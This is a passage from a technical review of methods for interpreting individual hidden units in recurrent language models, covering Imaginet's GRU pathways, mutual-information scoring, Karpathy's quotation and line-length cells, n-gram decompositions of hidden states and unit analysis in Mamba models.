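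The paper prints the top contexts of three units, and one of them shows how easily a label can be too broad. The paper calls it the punctuation unit because all five of its top contexts end in a full stop or a closing bracket. In all five, the mark also comes directly after a year, as in "in 1921." and "1993-1998)". The label "closing punctuation after a year" therefore fits the list as well as "closing punctuation" does, and the list can't show whether the unit would respond to a full stop after an ordinary word.

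For another of the three units, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did more than inspect the list of top contexts. This unit peaks at the ends of words, and also inside longer words where a shorter one ends, for example after *according* in *accordingly*. It might have been recognising complete words or predicting that a space comes next. If it were predicting spaces, its activation should rise and fall with the probability that the model assigns to a space. The correlation between the two was only 0.08 over the whole training set, so they favoured the first explanation. The preprint has no such check for its ten units.

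### Units that help predict a dependency label

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, distinguishes concept search, which starts from a unit and looks for its concept, from neuron search, which starts from a concept and looks for its units. Reading top contexts is concept search. For grammatical relations, Kádár and colleagues first used neuron search to find units, then read those units' top contexts.

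The concepts in this experiment were dependency labels. An automatic parser assigned one to every word in the captions. In "the black dog", for example, *the* is a determiner, *black* is an adjectival modifier, and *dog* is the root, the word that the rest of the phrase depends on. For each pathway, Kádár and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the label of the current word. Such a model computes a score for each label $c$ at token $t$:

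$$s_c(t) = b_c + \boldsymbol{\beta}_c\cdot\mathbf{h}_t + \boldsymbol{\gamma}_c\cdot\mathbf{f}_t.$$

$\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden vector after the current word, and $\mathbf{f}_t$ is a long list of zeros and ones marking which n-grams the text contains at this point. For *dog* in "the nice dog", the n-gram features are the single words *the*, *nice* and *dog*, the pairs "the nice" and "nice dog", and the full trigram, each with its distance from the current word. The window covers up to four words. The coefficients $\boldsymbol{\beta}_c$ weight the hidden units in the score, and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_c$ weight the n-grams.

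The regression includes n-gram features to separate what the hidden units add from what the last few words already supply. Suppose a unit is active only at the word *his*. Because *his* is nearly always a possessive, a regression on activations alone would give this unit a large coefficient for the possessive label, even though the unit only identifies one word. With the n-gram features included, the regression can get the same information from the feature for *his*. A unit should then get a large coefficient only if it adds something more, such as a more abstract category or information from earlier in the sentence.

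For each label, Kádár and colleagues took the five units with the largest coefficients in absolute value. For five labels in each pathway, they printed contexts for one of these units. In the table below, the regression predicts the label of the last word in each context.

| Label | Pathway | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Possessive | Textual | dog sticking his; child brushing their |
| Possessive | Visual | player holds his; ball with her |
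| Numeral | Textual | woman holding two; group of three |
| Numeral | Visual | pole in two; steeple and two |
| Conjunction | Visual | some rocks and; for construction or |
| Auxiliary verb | Visual | tennis player is; but they are |
| Preposition | Visual | area surrounded by; a field with |
| Adverbial modifier | Textual | in a very; others watch very |

Several of these units group different words with the same grammatical function. The Textual possessive unit is active at *his*, *her* and *their*, the Textual numeral unit at *two* and *three*, and the Visual conjunction unit at *and* and *or*. Others seem to respond to one word. All four printed contexts for the adverbial unit end in *very*, and all four for the Visual numeral unit end in *two*. Kádár and colleagues note that some units appear to provide only lexical cues.

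The large coefficients of single-word units are surprising, because the n-gram features already identify *very* and *two*. A likely reason is that regressions with so many features usually penalize the squared size of the weights. Suppose the possessive score has to rise by 3 at *his*, *her* and *their*. With word features, this takes three weights of 3, and the squared penalty is 27. If one unit has an activation of 3 at all three words, a single weight of 1 produces the same increase with a penalty of 1. The regression will then rely on the unit, even though the unit adds no information about these words. A large coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of abstract grammatical knowledge than it was meant to be.

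The contexts can also fit a narrower label than the one the regression predicted. Three of the four printed contexts for the Textual possessive unit contain *brushing*, and the other contains *sticking*. In captions, the next word is probably *teeth*, *hair* or *head*. The unit might respond to possessives in general or only to those before a body part, and the second would be more useful to a language model.

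The Textual unit for objects of prepositions is harder to interpret. Its contexts include "at a baseball", "in a baseball", "around a dirt" and "on a grass", and Kádár and colleagues describe all of the top 20 as a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors. But in captions, *baseball*, *dirt* and *grass* often modify another noun, as in *baseball field* or *dirt road*, and then the object of the preposition has not appeared yet. Another context is "at a professional", where a noun almost certainly follows. The unit could be active while a phrase is still waiting for its main noun. Kádár and colleagues also selected units by the absolute value of their coefficients and do not print the signs, so this unit's coefficient could be negative, and a high activation would then make the object label less likely.

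They also don't report how accurately the regression predicted the labels with and without the activations, so a reader can't tell how much the hidden vector improved predictions beyond what the last four words allowed. The reader knows which units had the largest coefficients for a label, but not whether even those units made a noticeable difference.

### Measuring association with mutual information

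The article replaces coefficients and chosen examples with a score for every unit. Kádár and colleagues measure how strongly a unit's activation is associated with the context in which it occurs. They use mutual information:

$$I(A_i;C)=\sum_{a}\sum_{c}p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}.$$

$A_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, sorted into 20 bins that each hold 5% of the tokens, and $C$ is the context. The sum runs over all pairs of a bin $a$ and a context $c$. If activation and context are independent, $p(a,c)$ equals $p(a)\,p(c)$, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. The score is higher when the activation gives more information about the context.

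Each unit has a score for each of six kinds of context: the current word, the last two words, the last three words, and the dependency labels of the last one, two or three words. For example, "man riding a" is a word trigram, and its label trigram is root, modifying clause, determiner. Many different phrases share this label trigram, so a unit could be strongly associated with it without responding to any particular word.

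A small invented case with only two bins and two contexts shows how the calculation works. Suppose a unit's activation is high at 5% of tokens and low at the rest, and food words make up 10% of tokens:

| | Food | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With natural logarithms, the mutual information is

$$0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.005}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.045}+0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.095}+0.89\ln\frac{0.89}{0.855}$$
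$$\approx 0.083-0.015-0.028+0.036=0.076\text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The mutual information looks small for a hidden unit that most readers would call a food detector. When the hidden unit's activation is high, the probability of a food word rises from 10% to 80%, so about 16 of 20 contexts drawn from its high activations would involve food. But its activation is high at only one token in 20, and it misses 60% of the food words. Mutual information accounts for these misses, which don't appear in a list of top contexts.

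The score also does not depend on which part of the activation range a context is associated with. If the two rows of the table were swapped, the unit's activation would usually be high and would drop at food words, but the mutual information would still be 0.076. A unit can therefore have a high score because of its lowest or middle activations, while its top contexts show nothing of interest.

No unit can separate dependency labels perfectly, because the parser reads the whole caption before it labels a word, while a hidden unit depends only on the words so far. In "a man riding a wave", *man* is the root, but in "a man is riding a wave" it is the subject. The hidden vector after "a man" is identical in both captions, so no unit can tell the two labels apart at that point. This limit applies to all the networks, so it shouldn't favour one over another.

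### Comparing the networks

For each kind of context, Kádár and colleagues compared two networks by taking the median score over all the units in each network and computing the logarithm of the ratio between the medians. If the Textual median were 0.30 and the Visual median 0.25, the log ratio would be $\ln 1.2$, or about 0.18. A value of 0 means the medians are equal, and a negative value means the Visual median is higher.

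They estimated the uncertainty with 5,000 bootstrap replicates. Each replicate is a new sample of the same size, drawn from the data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The items here were presumably the units. The spread of the log ratio across replicates shows how much it depends on which units happen to be in the sample.

The log ratios of Textual to Visual were much higher for dependency labels than for words, and the bootstrap distributions for the two types of context did not overlap. Kádár and colleagues had found the same pattern in the preprint, where they used TurboParser instead of spaCy, so the result probably isn't an artifact of one parser. Compared with Visual units, the typical Textual unit therefore has a stronger association with grammatical context than its association with words would suggest.

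The article's standalone language model, which never learned from images, helps explain this difference. Its scores were close to those of the Textual pathway. The log ratios between these two networks were similar for words and labels, and their bootstrap distributions overlapped. If anything, the Textual units had a slightly stronger association with labels. Sharing embeddings with an image model seems to have had little effect, so the most likely cause of the difference is the task of predicting the next word.

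Kádár and colleagues compare ratios because the raw scores for different kinds of context are not comparable. A score depends partly on how many different contexts there are. If every word trigram in the corpus occurred only once, each trigram would identify the activation's bin exactly. Any unit would then reach the maximum score for 20 equal bins, $\ln 20$ or about 3.0 nats, even if its activations were random. Some trigrams do recur in captions, but the rare ones still inflate the scores. Single dependency labels inflate them less, because there are only a few dozen labels and each occurs many times.

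Taking a ratio does not remove this inflation entirely. Suppose that the true medians are 0.30 and 0.25 for both words and labels, and that rare words add 0.30 to both word medians. The log ratio for labels stays at 0.18, but the ratio for words falls to $\ln(0.60/0.55)$, or about 0.09. The Textual pathway would then seem to have a larger advantage for labels than for words, although its true advantage is the same for both. This bias is in the same direction as the published difference, but nobody has shown that it accounts for that difference, and it cannot turn a Visual advantage into a Textual one. A researcher could estimate the inflation by shuffling each unit's activations among the tokens and recomputing the scores, then subtract the result from the original scores.

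A unit can also be strongly associated with dependency labels without representing anything more abstract than a short list of words, because some words nearly always have the same label. *A* is a determiner and *and* is a conjunction in almost any caption, whereas *dog* can be a subject, an object, the object of a preposition or the root. A unit that responds only to articles therefore scores well on labels. If determiners make up a fifth of all tokens, a unit with one value at determiners and another everywhere else has a mutual information of 0.50 nats with the determiner label, several times that of the food unit above. This raises the question of whether an association with labels supports the conclusion in the article's abstract that language models "react more strongly to abstract contexts that represent syntactic constructions".

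This matters because the two pathways respond to different words. Omission scores, the same authors' measure of word importance, show that determiners and prepositions affect the Textual pathway relatively more, and nouns and adjectives the Visual pathway. Sensitivity to function words could therefore produce at least part of the result for dependency labels. The preprint's regression included n-gram features to try to separate grammar from word identity, but the article has no equivalent control. Such a control could measure how much the activation reveals about the label when the word is known.

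A later study supports the broader contrast between the pathways. Poerner and colleagues re-implemented Imaginet and constructed inputs to activate its units as strongly as possible. The inputs for the visual model rarely contained function words, while those for the language model sometimes had grammatical sequences, such as "under an", before the word that the unit predicts. They concluded that the language model had learned some syntax and that the visual model mostly ignored function words. Their examples come from the output layers, not the GRU units, so they are evidence about the pathways more than about any hidden unit.

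### Units 511, 735 and 875

Medians describe a typical unit. The highest-scoring units for dependency trigrams are extreme cases, and Kádár and colleagues print these top contexts for them:

| Network | Unit | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone language model | 511 | cookie attached to; people sitting in; purses sitting on; and talks on; desserts sitting next |
| Textual pathway | 735 | male on a; person rides a; man carrying a; man on a; person on a |
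| Visual pathway | 875 | man riding a; man wearing a; is wearing a; a post next; one person is |

Kádár and colleagues think all three units respond to much the same construction, or part of it, in which a participle or prepositional phrase modifies a person or animal that is the subject or root of the sentence. They find the pattern less clear for the Visual unit, where only two of the five contexts clearly fit, "man riding a" and "man wearing a".

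The Textual unit fits this description well, except for "person rides a", which has an ordinary verb instead of a participle. Unit 511 fits less well, because cookies, purses and desserts are not animate, and the parser labels these nouns, and even *people*, as objects of prepositions. "A noun followed by a participle" would describe this unit better, since it covers four of the five contexts. The three units may still have something in common, but the printed contexts are weak evidence that they respond to the same construction.

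The five strongest contexts of unit 735 all contain *man*, *male* or *person* and end in *a*, so they again leave open whether the unit responds to grammatical structure or to particular words. Its high score for dependency trigrams means that its activation is informative about grammatical context in general, but a unit that responds to a word for a person and a following article would produce the same five contexts. Testing the unit on "zebra near the" and "dogs chasing some", which have similar structures but different words, would help distinguish these explanations.

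Kádár and colleagues found a more varied example by looking through the contexts of other high-scoring units. Unit 324 of the standalone language model is active at "people preparing", "man preparing", "teenager preparing" and "gets ready". The last shares no word with the others, so a single word cannot explain the list. The word *to* could follow any of these phrases, and the unit may be tracking that instead of the idea of preparation. Like the examples in the preprint, this unit was chosen by eye.

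A unit's mutual information score reflects its activity across the full range, while the table shows only its top five contexts. The highest bin alone holds about 13,000 tokens, and the score treats them all alike. The three contexts for unit 875 that don't fit the pattern therefore don't contradict its high score, which could come from the rest of the top bin or from another part of the range. For the same reason, the five contexts for unit 735, which all fit, don't explain its score.

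The article plots the distributions of scores but prints contexts only for units 511, 735, 875 and 324. A more complete report would also print contexts from units at several points along each distribution, including the middle. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) is more systematic. It calculates the mutual information between whether each neuron is active and the token's position in a text of 2,048 tokens, and plots the neurons individually, coloured by type of pattern. Position is a much simpler property than grammatical context, and this method doesn't require a reader to judge whether a list of phrases has a theme.

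The unit numbers 511, 735 and 875 are also specific to particular trained networks, because training starts from random weights and another run could distribute the same information differently among the units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this with four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies' accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then paired each unit in one copy with the most similar unit in another. In the first layer, activations correlated at close to 1 in the best pairs but only about 0.3 in the worst. Some features had no single matching unit in the other copy.

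Li and colleagues also found that small groups of units in different copies could represent the same features even when the individual units did not match. Something similar may be true of GRUs, so a second training run of Imaginet might have no unit like 735 but several units that jointly carry the same information. The article's bootstrap does not address this, because it resamples units from networks already trained. Training each network several times would show whether units like these appear regularly and whether the difference between the Textual and Visual medians is stable.

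## When a unit depends on words outside the n-gram

A hidden unit's activation depends on the whole prefix, so a trigram can omit words that affected it. For example, the preprint lists "with passengers driving" for the vehicle unit, but readers can't tell from this trigram whether the caption had already mentioned a bus.

In a convolutional network for text, a filter's only input is the words in its window, so this problem doesn't arise. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained classifiers on reviews of films, electronics and businesses, with filters that cover two, three or four words. A filter gives each word in its window a score that depends on the word and its position, then adds the scores up. One filter gave "still working perfect" 6.42, the sum of 1.58 for *still*, 1.22 for *working* and 3.62 for *perfect*,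 and it would give these three words the same total in any review.

A GRU unit can have different activations at the end of the same trigram. The invented food unit reached 0.625 at the end of "carrots with rice" in one caption and 0.656 in another, where "broccoli and" came first. The unit keeps half of its old value at each word. *Broccoli* raised it to 0.5 four words before *rice*, so $0.5 \times 0.5^4 \approx 0.031$ remained, which accounts for the difference. A trigram list shows the higher value but leaves out *broccoli*, the word that caused the increase.

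### How long a unit holds a value

Applying the GRU update repeatedly, starting from zero, gives the activation of one unit as a sum over all the words so far:

$$h_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\,\tilde h_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-z_s).$$

At word $t$ the unit adds $z_t\tilde h_t$ to its state, and a fraction $\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-z_s)$ of that contribution remains at word $T$. If the update gate has the same value $z$ at every step, the fraction remaining after $k$ steps is $(1-z)^k$.

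| Update gate | Left after 3 words | Left after 5 words | Words until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 59% | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 95% | 69 |
| 0.003 | 99% | 98.5% | 231 |

A trigram window suits units with large gates much better than units with small ones. A unit with a gate of 0.1 keeps almost three quarters of its earlier value through the window. To keep half of a value for 230 steps, a unit needs a gate of $1-0.5^{1/230}$, or about 0.003. Imaginet's steepened gate reaches 0.003 when its input is about −1.5, while a standard logistic gate needs an input of −5.8.

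A unit's average gate is a poor guide to how long the unit holds a value. Ten steps with a gate of 0.1 leave 35% of the value. Nine steps with a gate of 0 and one with a gate of 1 have the same average but leave nothing, because the gate of 1 replaces the old value completely. To find how much of a value remains, a researcher has to multiply together one minus the gate at each step.

Since Imaginet's activations are never negative, a program can also print, beside each context, the share of the activation that dates from before the window of $n$ words:

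$$\frac{h_{T-n}\prod_{s=T-n+1}^{T}(1-z_s)}{h_T}.$$

When "carrots with rice" follows "broccoli and", the earlier words account for $0.25\times0.125/0.656$, or about 5%, of the high activation. If their share were 90%, the printed trigram would have contributed little to it.

A low share doesn't prove that the earlier words were irrelevant, though. The gates and the candidate at each step depend on the entire previous hidden vector, so an earlier word can also affect a unit through other units. A unit can also maintain its own value through its candidate. If the candidate is 5 whenever the previous activation was 5, the unit stays at 5 whatever the gate's value, so it can stay active for 230 steps without a gate near 0.003.

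A more direct check is to keep the window fixed and vary the words before it. For the food unit, the activation at the end of "carrots with rice" stays between 0.625 and 0.75, whatever words come before it. In a trained network, this range might be narrow for one unit and cover most of the scale for another. Taking the earlier words from real captions is safer, because the network may respond oddly to a phrase with no beginning or an ungrammatical one.

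### Units that carry information forward in Imaginet

Kádár and colleagues noticed possible carry-over in two of the units that help predict dependency labels in the Visual pathway. One has a large coefficient for the label "object of a preposition", but all five of its printed contexts end at *of*, before the object appears, as in "several bunches of" and "has trays of". The other has a large coefficient for conjuncts, which are words joined to an earlier one by a conjunction, like *chairs* in "tables and chairs". Its contexts include "greenery and", "colored circles and" and "wooden furniture and".

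The regression predicts the label of the current word. Since *of* is a preposition, a high activation there seems useless for recognising an object. Kádár and colleagues infer that the unit must still be active at the next word, where the object can appear.

The preprint doesn't give the coefficient's sign, so a simpler explanation is possible. If the sign is negative, a high activation at *of* correctly lowers the score of the object label for *of* itself, and no activation has to carry over to later words. The conjunct unit is slightly better evidence of carry-over. One of its contexts, "furniture and a", ends one word later than the others and could come from the same caption as "wooden furniture and". If it does, the unit was still near its maximum one word after *and*. The preprint doesn't report the activations at the words following these contexts, although they are in the activation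 matrix and would have been easy to check.

The preprint's plots of whole captions are more direct evidence. Kádár and colleagues looked through the top 5-grams of Visual units for interesting cases and plotted those units' activation at every word of ten example captions. Some units respond to words on one topic and then stay active until the caption ends, as one would expect in the Visual pathway. One other unit is active at "next to a" and "next to an", and another at a numeral followed by a word for a person.

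One unit in the plots responds to food, modestly at the first food word in a caption and much more strongly at a second. In one caption it rises at *broccoli*, falls over "on a", rises at *plate*, rises further at *with* and peaks at *potatoes*. On "broccoli on a plate with potatoes", the invented food unit would instead fall from 0.5 at *broccoli* to 0.031 at *with*, then rise to 0.516 at *potatoes*, barely higher than at the first food word.

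The trained unit therefore does more than hold a slowly fading value. It may be combining the earlier food word with signs that another is coming, although *plate* and *with* might raise its value even in a caption without broccoli. Running "a plate with potatoes" through the network would help distinguish these explanations. The unit's top 20 5-grams all contain several food items, as in "vegetables and meat with chopsticks", so a reader could guess from them that it responds to combinations of foods. But if the words in the potato caption are consecutive, its last five are "on a plate with potatoes", which contain only one food item, and windows like that would make the unit look like an ordinary food detector.

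Kádár and colleagues plotted only captions in which the unit's activation was in its highest decile. The plots show how a high activation builds up, but not how often the same kind of phrase fails to produce one. A caption that mentions two foods but leaves the unit near zero would contradict the proposed meaning, and the selection excludes such captions. Plotting randomly chosen captions with two foods would be a fairer test.

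### Cells for quotations, line length and indentation

The long-range patterns that Karpathy and colleagues found are much longer than an image caption. They trained character-level language models on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). Besides the cells for quotations and line length, they found cells that switch on inside comments and strings, or inside the brackets after an *if* statement. Another cell's value grows as the code is indented more deeply.

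The quotation cell would be hard to recognise from a list of its top contexts. Its value is similar at every character inside a quotation, so tiny differences decide which positions reach the top 20. With five-character windows, the reader would see fragments of ordinary words, because the opening quotation mark might be 200 characters earlier. A unit that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural until the verb appears would be similarly hard to recognise.

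The line-length cell's value is highest at the start of a line and falls with each character, so a list of its top windows would contain a line break in every entry, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the cell detects line breaks. The list would omit the lower values, which show the gradual fall that makes the cell useful for predicting the next break. The indentation cell's list would similarly contain only the most deeply indented code and hide the cell's graded response to shallower levels.

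Colouring running text avoids both problems. It shows where a value changes, along with the surrounding characters that might have caused the change. A simpler compromise would be to keep the ranked list but print the whole prefix of each context, with the activation at every token. For a unit that has stayed high for a long time, the program could also mark the token where its value last rose sharply.

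The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though Karpathy and colleagues passed error signals back through at most 100 during training, which could therefore never directly connect a mistake with a character further away than that. They suggest, but did not test, that such cells develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every character, and a rule for holding a value until the closing mark doesn't have to include a length.

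Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) offer indirect support from small artificial tasks in *The RNN Homunculus*. They trained networks to classify sequences in which all but two tokens are filler. These two tokens come from one of two groups, and the label depends on which group it is and whether the tokens are equal. In the hard sequences the two tokens are at opposite ends, while in the easy ones both are in the last ten positions.

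When trained only on hard sequences, GRUs and LSTMs with ten hidden units fell to about 50% accuracy as the sequences grew longer. A model can reach 50% by recognising the group from one token and guessing the rest. When a fifth of the training sequences were easy, average accuracy stayed at roughly 90% or higher, even though all the test sequences were hard. Ungated networks still failed on long sequences. Including easy sequences for only one group of tokens also improved accuracy on the other group, though by less, which suggests the networks had learned something general about when to hold a value.

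Fan and colleagues explain the result by noting that a network has to learn useful gate values, and that the error signal for an early gate also fades over a long sequence. The easy sequences are as long as the hard ones, but their informative tokens are close to the end, so the signal crosses fewer steps and fades less. The network uses the same gate weights at every position, so what it learns there can also work over longer distances. This experiment doesn't fully match the case of the quotation cell, because most of the training sequences still had their informative tokens at opposite ends, whereas Karpathy and colleagues cut off every error signal at 100 characters.

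Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). An LSTM's forget gate sets the fraction of the old cell value that remains, so it corresponds to $1-z$ in Imaginet's GRU. Several cells, which they describe as nearly perfect integrators, had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9. No cell's forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so none responded only to the current character.

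However, the cut-off of 0.9 is too low to identify long-range cells. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 loses half its value in less than seven characters. To keep half its value for 230 characters, a cell needs an average forget gate value closer to 0.997, unless it keeps renewing its value. Both kinds of cell appear in the same corner of the plot.

In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the update gates were rarely below 0.1, so units there mostly replaced their values within a few characters. Short n-grams should describe these units fairly well, but could be much less informative about units in higher layers.

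Comparisons with n-gram models suggest that distant text affects a recurrent network's predictions as well as a few striking cells. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had a cross-entropy of 1.077, against 1.195 for a 20-gram model (lower is better). On the kernel code, the figures were 0.84 and 0.889. Some of this advantage probably comes from better use of short contexts, because most long character sequences are too rare for an n-gram model to learn from. But Karpathy and colleagues found that the LSTM also did better on special characters that depend on distant text.

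### Splitting a hidden state into n-grams

A convolutional filter's score divides exactly into contributions from the words in its window. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, derived an approximate equivalent for recurrent networks that covers the whole prefix. They write the network's update as $\mathbf{h}_t=f(x_t,\mathbf{h}_{t-1})$ and replace it with a linear approximation around a previous state of zero:

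$$\mathbf{h}_t\approx g(x_t)+A(x_t)\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1}.$$

The vector $g(x_t)=f(x_t,\mathbf{0})$ is the hidden state that the word would produce at the start of a sentence. The matrix $A(x_t)$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, also evaluated at zero, and describes how the word transforms what came before it. Both depend only on the current word. Substituting the same approximation for $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$, then for $\mathbf{h}_{t-2}$ and so on, gives

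$$\mathbf{h}_t\approx\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{v}_{i:t},\qquad \mathbf{v}_{i:t}=A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,g(x_i).$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_{i:t}$ depends only on the words from $i$ to $t$, so Sun and Lu treat it as the network's representation of that n-gram. The hidden state is the sum of these representations over all n-grams that end at the current word, from that word alone to the entire prefix.

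For the invented food unit the decomposition is exact, because its gate is constant and its candidate depends only on the current word. At the end of "broccoli and carrots with rice", the components are:

| N-gram | Component |
|---|---|
| rice | 0.5 |
| with rice | 0 |
| carrots with rice | 0.125 |
| and carrots with rice | 0 |
| broccoli and carrots with rice | 0.031 |

The components add up to 0.656. The three n-grams that fit in a trigram window account for 0.625, and the 5-gram accounts for the rest.

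In a trained GRU, the matrix $A$ is more complicated. In the notation for Imaginet's network it is

$$A(x_t)=\mathrm{diag}(1-\mathbf{z})+\mathrm{diag}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\odot\mathbf{z}')\,U_z+\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{z}\odot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}')\,U\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{r}),$$

where $\mathbf{z}'$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ are the slopes of the gate and candidate functions, and $\mathrm{diag}$ turns a vector into a diagonal matrix. The term $\mathrm{diag}(1-\mathbf{z})$ is each unit's retention of its own value. The other two terms contain the effects of the old state on the update gate and on the candidate, so information can pass from one unit to another. Multiplying a unit's values of $1-z$ along a sentence misses those effects.

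Sun and Lu first tested whether these n-gram components are enough on their own. They trained models that compute only the sum, with $A$ and $g$ taken from the GRU's equations, and compared them with standard GRUs. On short extracts from film reviews, the sum-only model classified 85.3% correctly and the GRU 84.9%. On full-length reviews, the sum-only model scored 89.6% and the GRU 87.2%. A third model, using only the single longest n-gram, did about as well on the extracts (85.0%) but scored only 50.2% on the full reviews, no better than guessing.

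In language modelling, the sum of n-grams performed almost as well as the GRU. On the Penn Treebank, its perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, was 111.1, compared with 110.1 for the GRU and 138.8 for the longest n-gram alone. The shorter n-grams evidently carry much of the useful information. But these models learned their weights in the simplified form, so their accuracy shows only that a sum of n-grams is sufficient for the tasks, not that a standard GRU works the same way.

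Sun and Lu also extracted the components from standard trained GRUs and LSTMs and scored each with the classifier's output weights, using 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. The component for a phrase such as "not good" is $A(\textit{good})\,g(\textit{not})$, which represents *not* after *good* has transformed it. Putting *not* before an adjective generally reversed the sign of the score for both positive and negative adjectives. The results for *very* were much worse at first. Sun and Lu suspected a lack of examples, since *very* appears 1,729 times in the training data and *not* 4,601 times. They got the expected strengthening effect after they trained their simplified models on the average over all positions in a sentence.

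The decomposition could also apply to a single unit, by taking the matching coordinate of every $\mathbf{v}_{i:t}$. A researcher could then check whether the printed trigram accounts for a high activation. However, Sun and Lu analysed only whole vectors and classification scores. The approximation also has errors, which would matter more for one unit. They predicted each hidden state from the true previous state and measured the error relative to the true state. When regularisation, which penalises large weights, was weak, the average error was 21.7% for the GRU and 46.6% for the LSTM. Stronger regularisation reduced these to 15.1% and 33.3%.

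These errors are for a single step, and they can accumulate over a sentence. *Broccoli* contributed only 5% of the food unit's final activation, and such errors could easily hide an effect that small. The approximation would probably work poorly for Imaginet, because it assumes small hidden states and Imaginet's activations go up to 5. Imaginet's candidate function is also flat below zero. If a word on its own gives the candidate a negative input, the slope is zero, and the approximation cannot represent the effect of an earlier word that raises the input above zero.

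### Units in current recurrent language models

GRUs and LSTMs are no longer the usual choice for language models, but recurrence has returned in newer designs. The most studied is Mamba, a state-space model. For one channel of a layer, *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) gives the update as

$$h_t=\bar{\mathbf{A}}_t h_{t-1}+\bar{\mathbf{B}}_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is a single number and $h_t$ is a small vector. The coefficients depend on the current input but not on the old state, so the update is linear in $h_{t-1}$. The expansion that Sun and Lu could only approximate for a GRU is therefore exact within one Mamba layer. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives it for Mamba-2, where the contribution of position $j$ to the output at position $t$ contains the factor

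$$\alpha_{t,j}=\prod_{u=j+1}^{t}\bar{A}_u.$$

This factor corresponds to the product of $1-z$ in a GRU. *LongMamba* (2025) uses the same kind of cumulative decay to sort channels into local ones, whose contents fade quickly, and global ones, whose contents last. This sorting would also help in choosing window lengths, since short n-grams are more likely to explain a local channel. *LaTIM* (2025) uses a token-by-token decomposition to measure how strongly positions influence each other in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. In every layer above the first, however, the input at position $j$ already contains information from earlier tokens, so a contribution from $j$ is not simply the contribution of the word at $j$.

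What counts as a hidden unit is less obvious in Mamba models than in GRUs. The closest match to a GRU unit might be one number in the recurrent state, but each channel has several of them. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) treats the channel as the unit in Mamba-1 and the head, a group of channels that share one gate, as the unit in Mamba-2. The gate, written $\Delta$, works much like a GRU's update gate, since a large value overwrites the state and a small one preserves it. The paper's Mamba-1 models have between 1,536 and 5,120 channels per layer, and its Mamba-2 models have between 24 and 80 heads.

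Their method resembles ranking contexts, but it starts from four classes of token, including line breaks and the marker at the start of a text, and finds the units whose gates respond most to each class. In the smallest Mamba-1 model, silencing the channels that specialise in the start marker raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than silencing an equal number of random channels. In the largest Mamba-2 model, silencing the specialised heads also raised the loss, as did silencing another set of 254 highly active heads, only 13 of which were among the specialised heads. Two reasonable ways of picking the most active heads thus gave almost entirely different sets.

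Other recent work moves away from single units. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) considers individual neurons too ambiguous for a direct comparison, because one neuron can respond to several concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the autoencoder turns 768 coordinates into 12,288 features. These features describe the vector passed between layers, whereas *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state.

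*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also looks in the recurrent state for concepts that a model needs for an answer but the prompt doesn't mention, such as *Seattle* in a question about the Space Needle. For every Mamba model, reading the state together with the vector passed between layers recovered such concepts better than reading that vector alone on at least five of six groups of tests. The method reads the state as a whole, so it cannot assign a concept to one unit.

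Some current models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, combine Mamba-2 layers with attention. Attention gives a token direct access to earlier positions, so a unit in these models can depend on distant words even if its recurrent state fades quickly.

Few researchers seem to have examined the top contexts of single recurrent units in any of these models. Such studies are especially hard to find for RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, and xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM. One variant of xLSTM stores its memory as a matrix, so a researcher would first have to decide whether to rank contexts by single entries, by rows or by the output the network computes from the matrix.

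## Searching for inputs the corpus does not contain

Printing a context's whole prefix shows every word that could have affected a unit, but the prefixes still come from sentences that people wrote about photographs. Poerner and colleagues raised two objections to searching only existing sentences.

Captions are nearly all grammatical, so a unit's top contexts will be grammatical too, even if the unit is insensitive to grammar. One Textual unit in the 2016 preprint has "broccoli on a" and "tomatoes on a" among its top trigrams. It might respond just as strongly to "a on tomatoes", but captions don't contain that sequence, so it can't appear in the list.

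The second objection is that a unit may respond to two concepts that seldom occur together, such as food and sport. Suppose the first food word in an input raises a unit's activation by 3, the first sports word raises it by 2.5, and further words of either kind add almost nothing. The top contexts will all be about food. An input with one word of each kind would raise the activation by 5.5, but few photographs show both.

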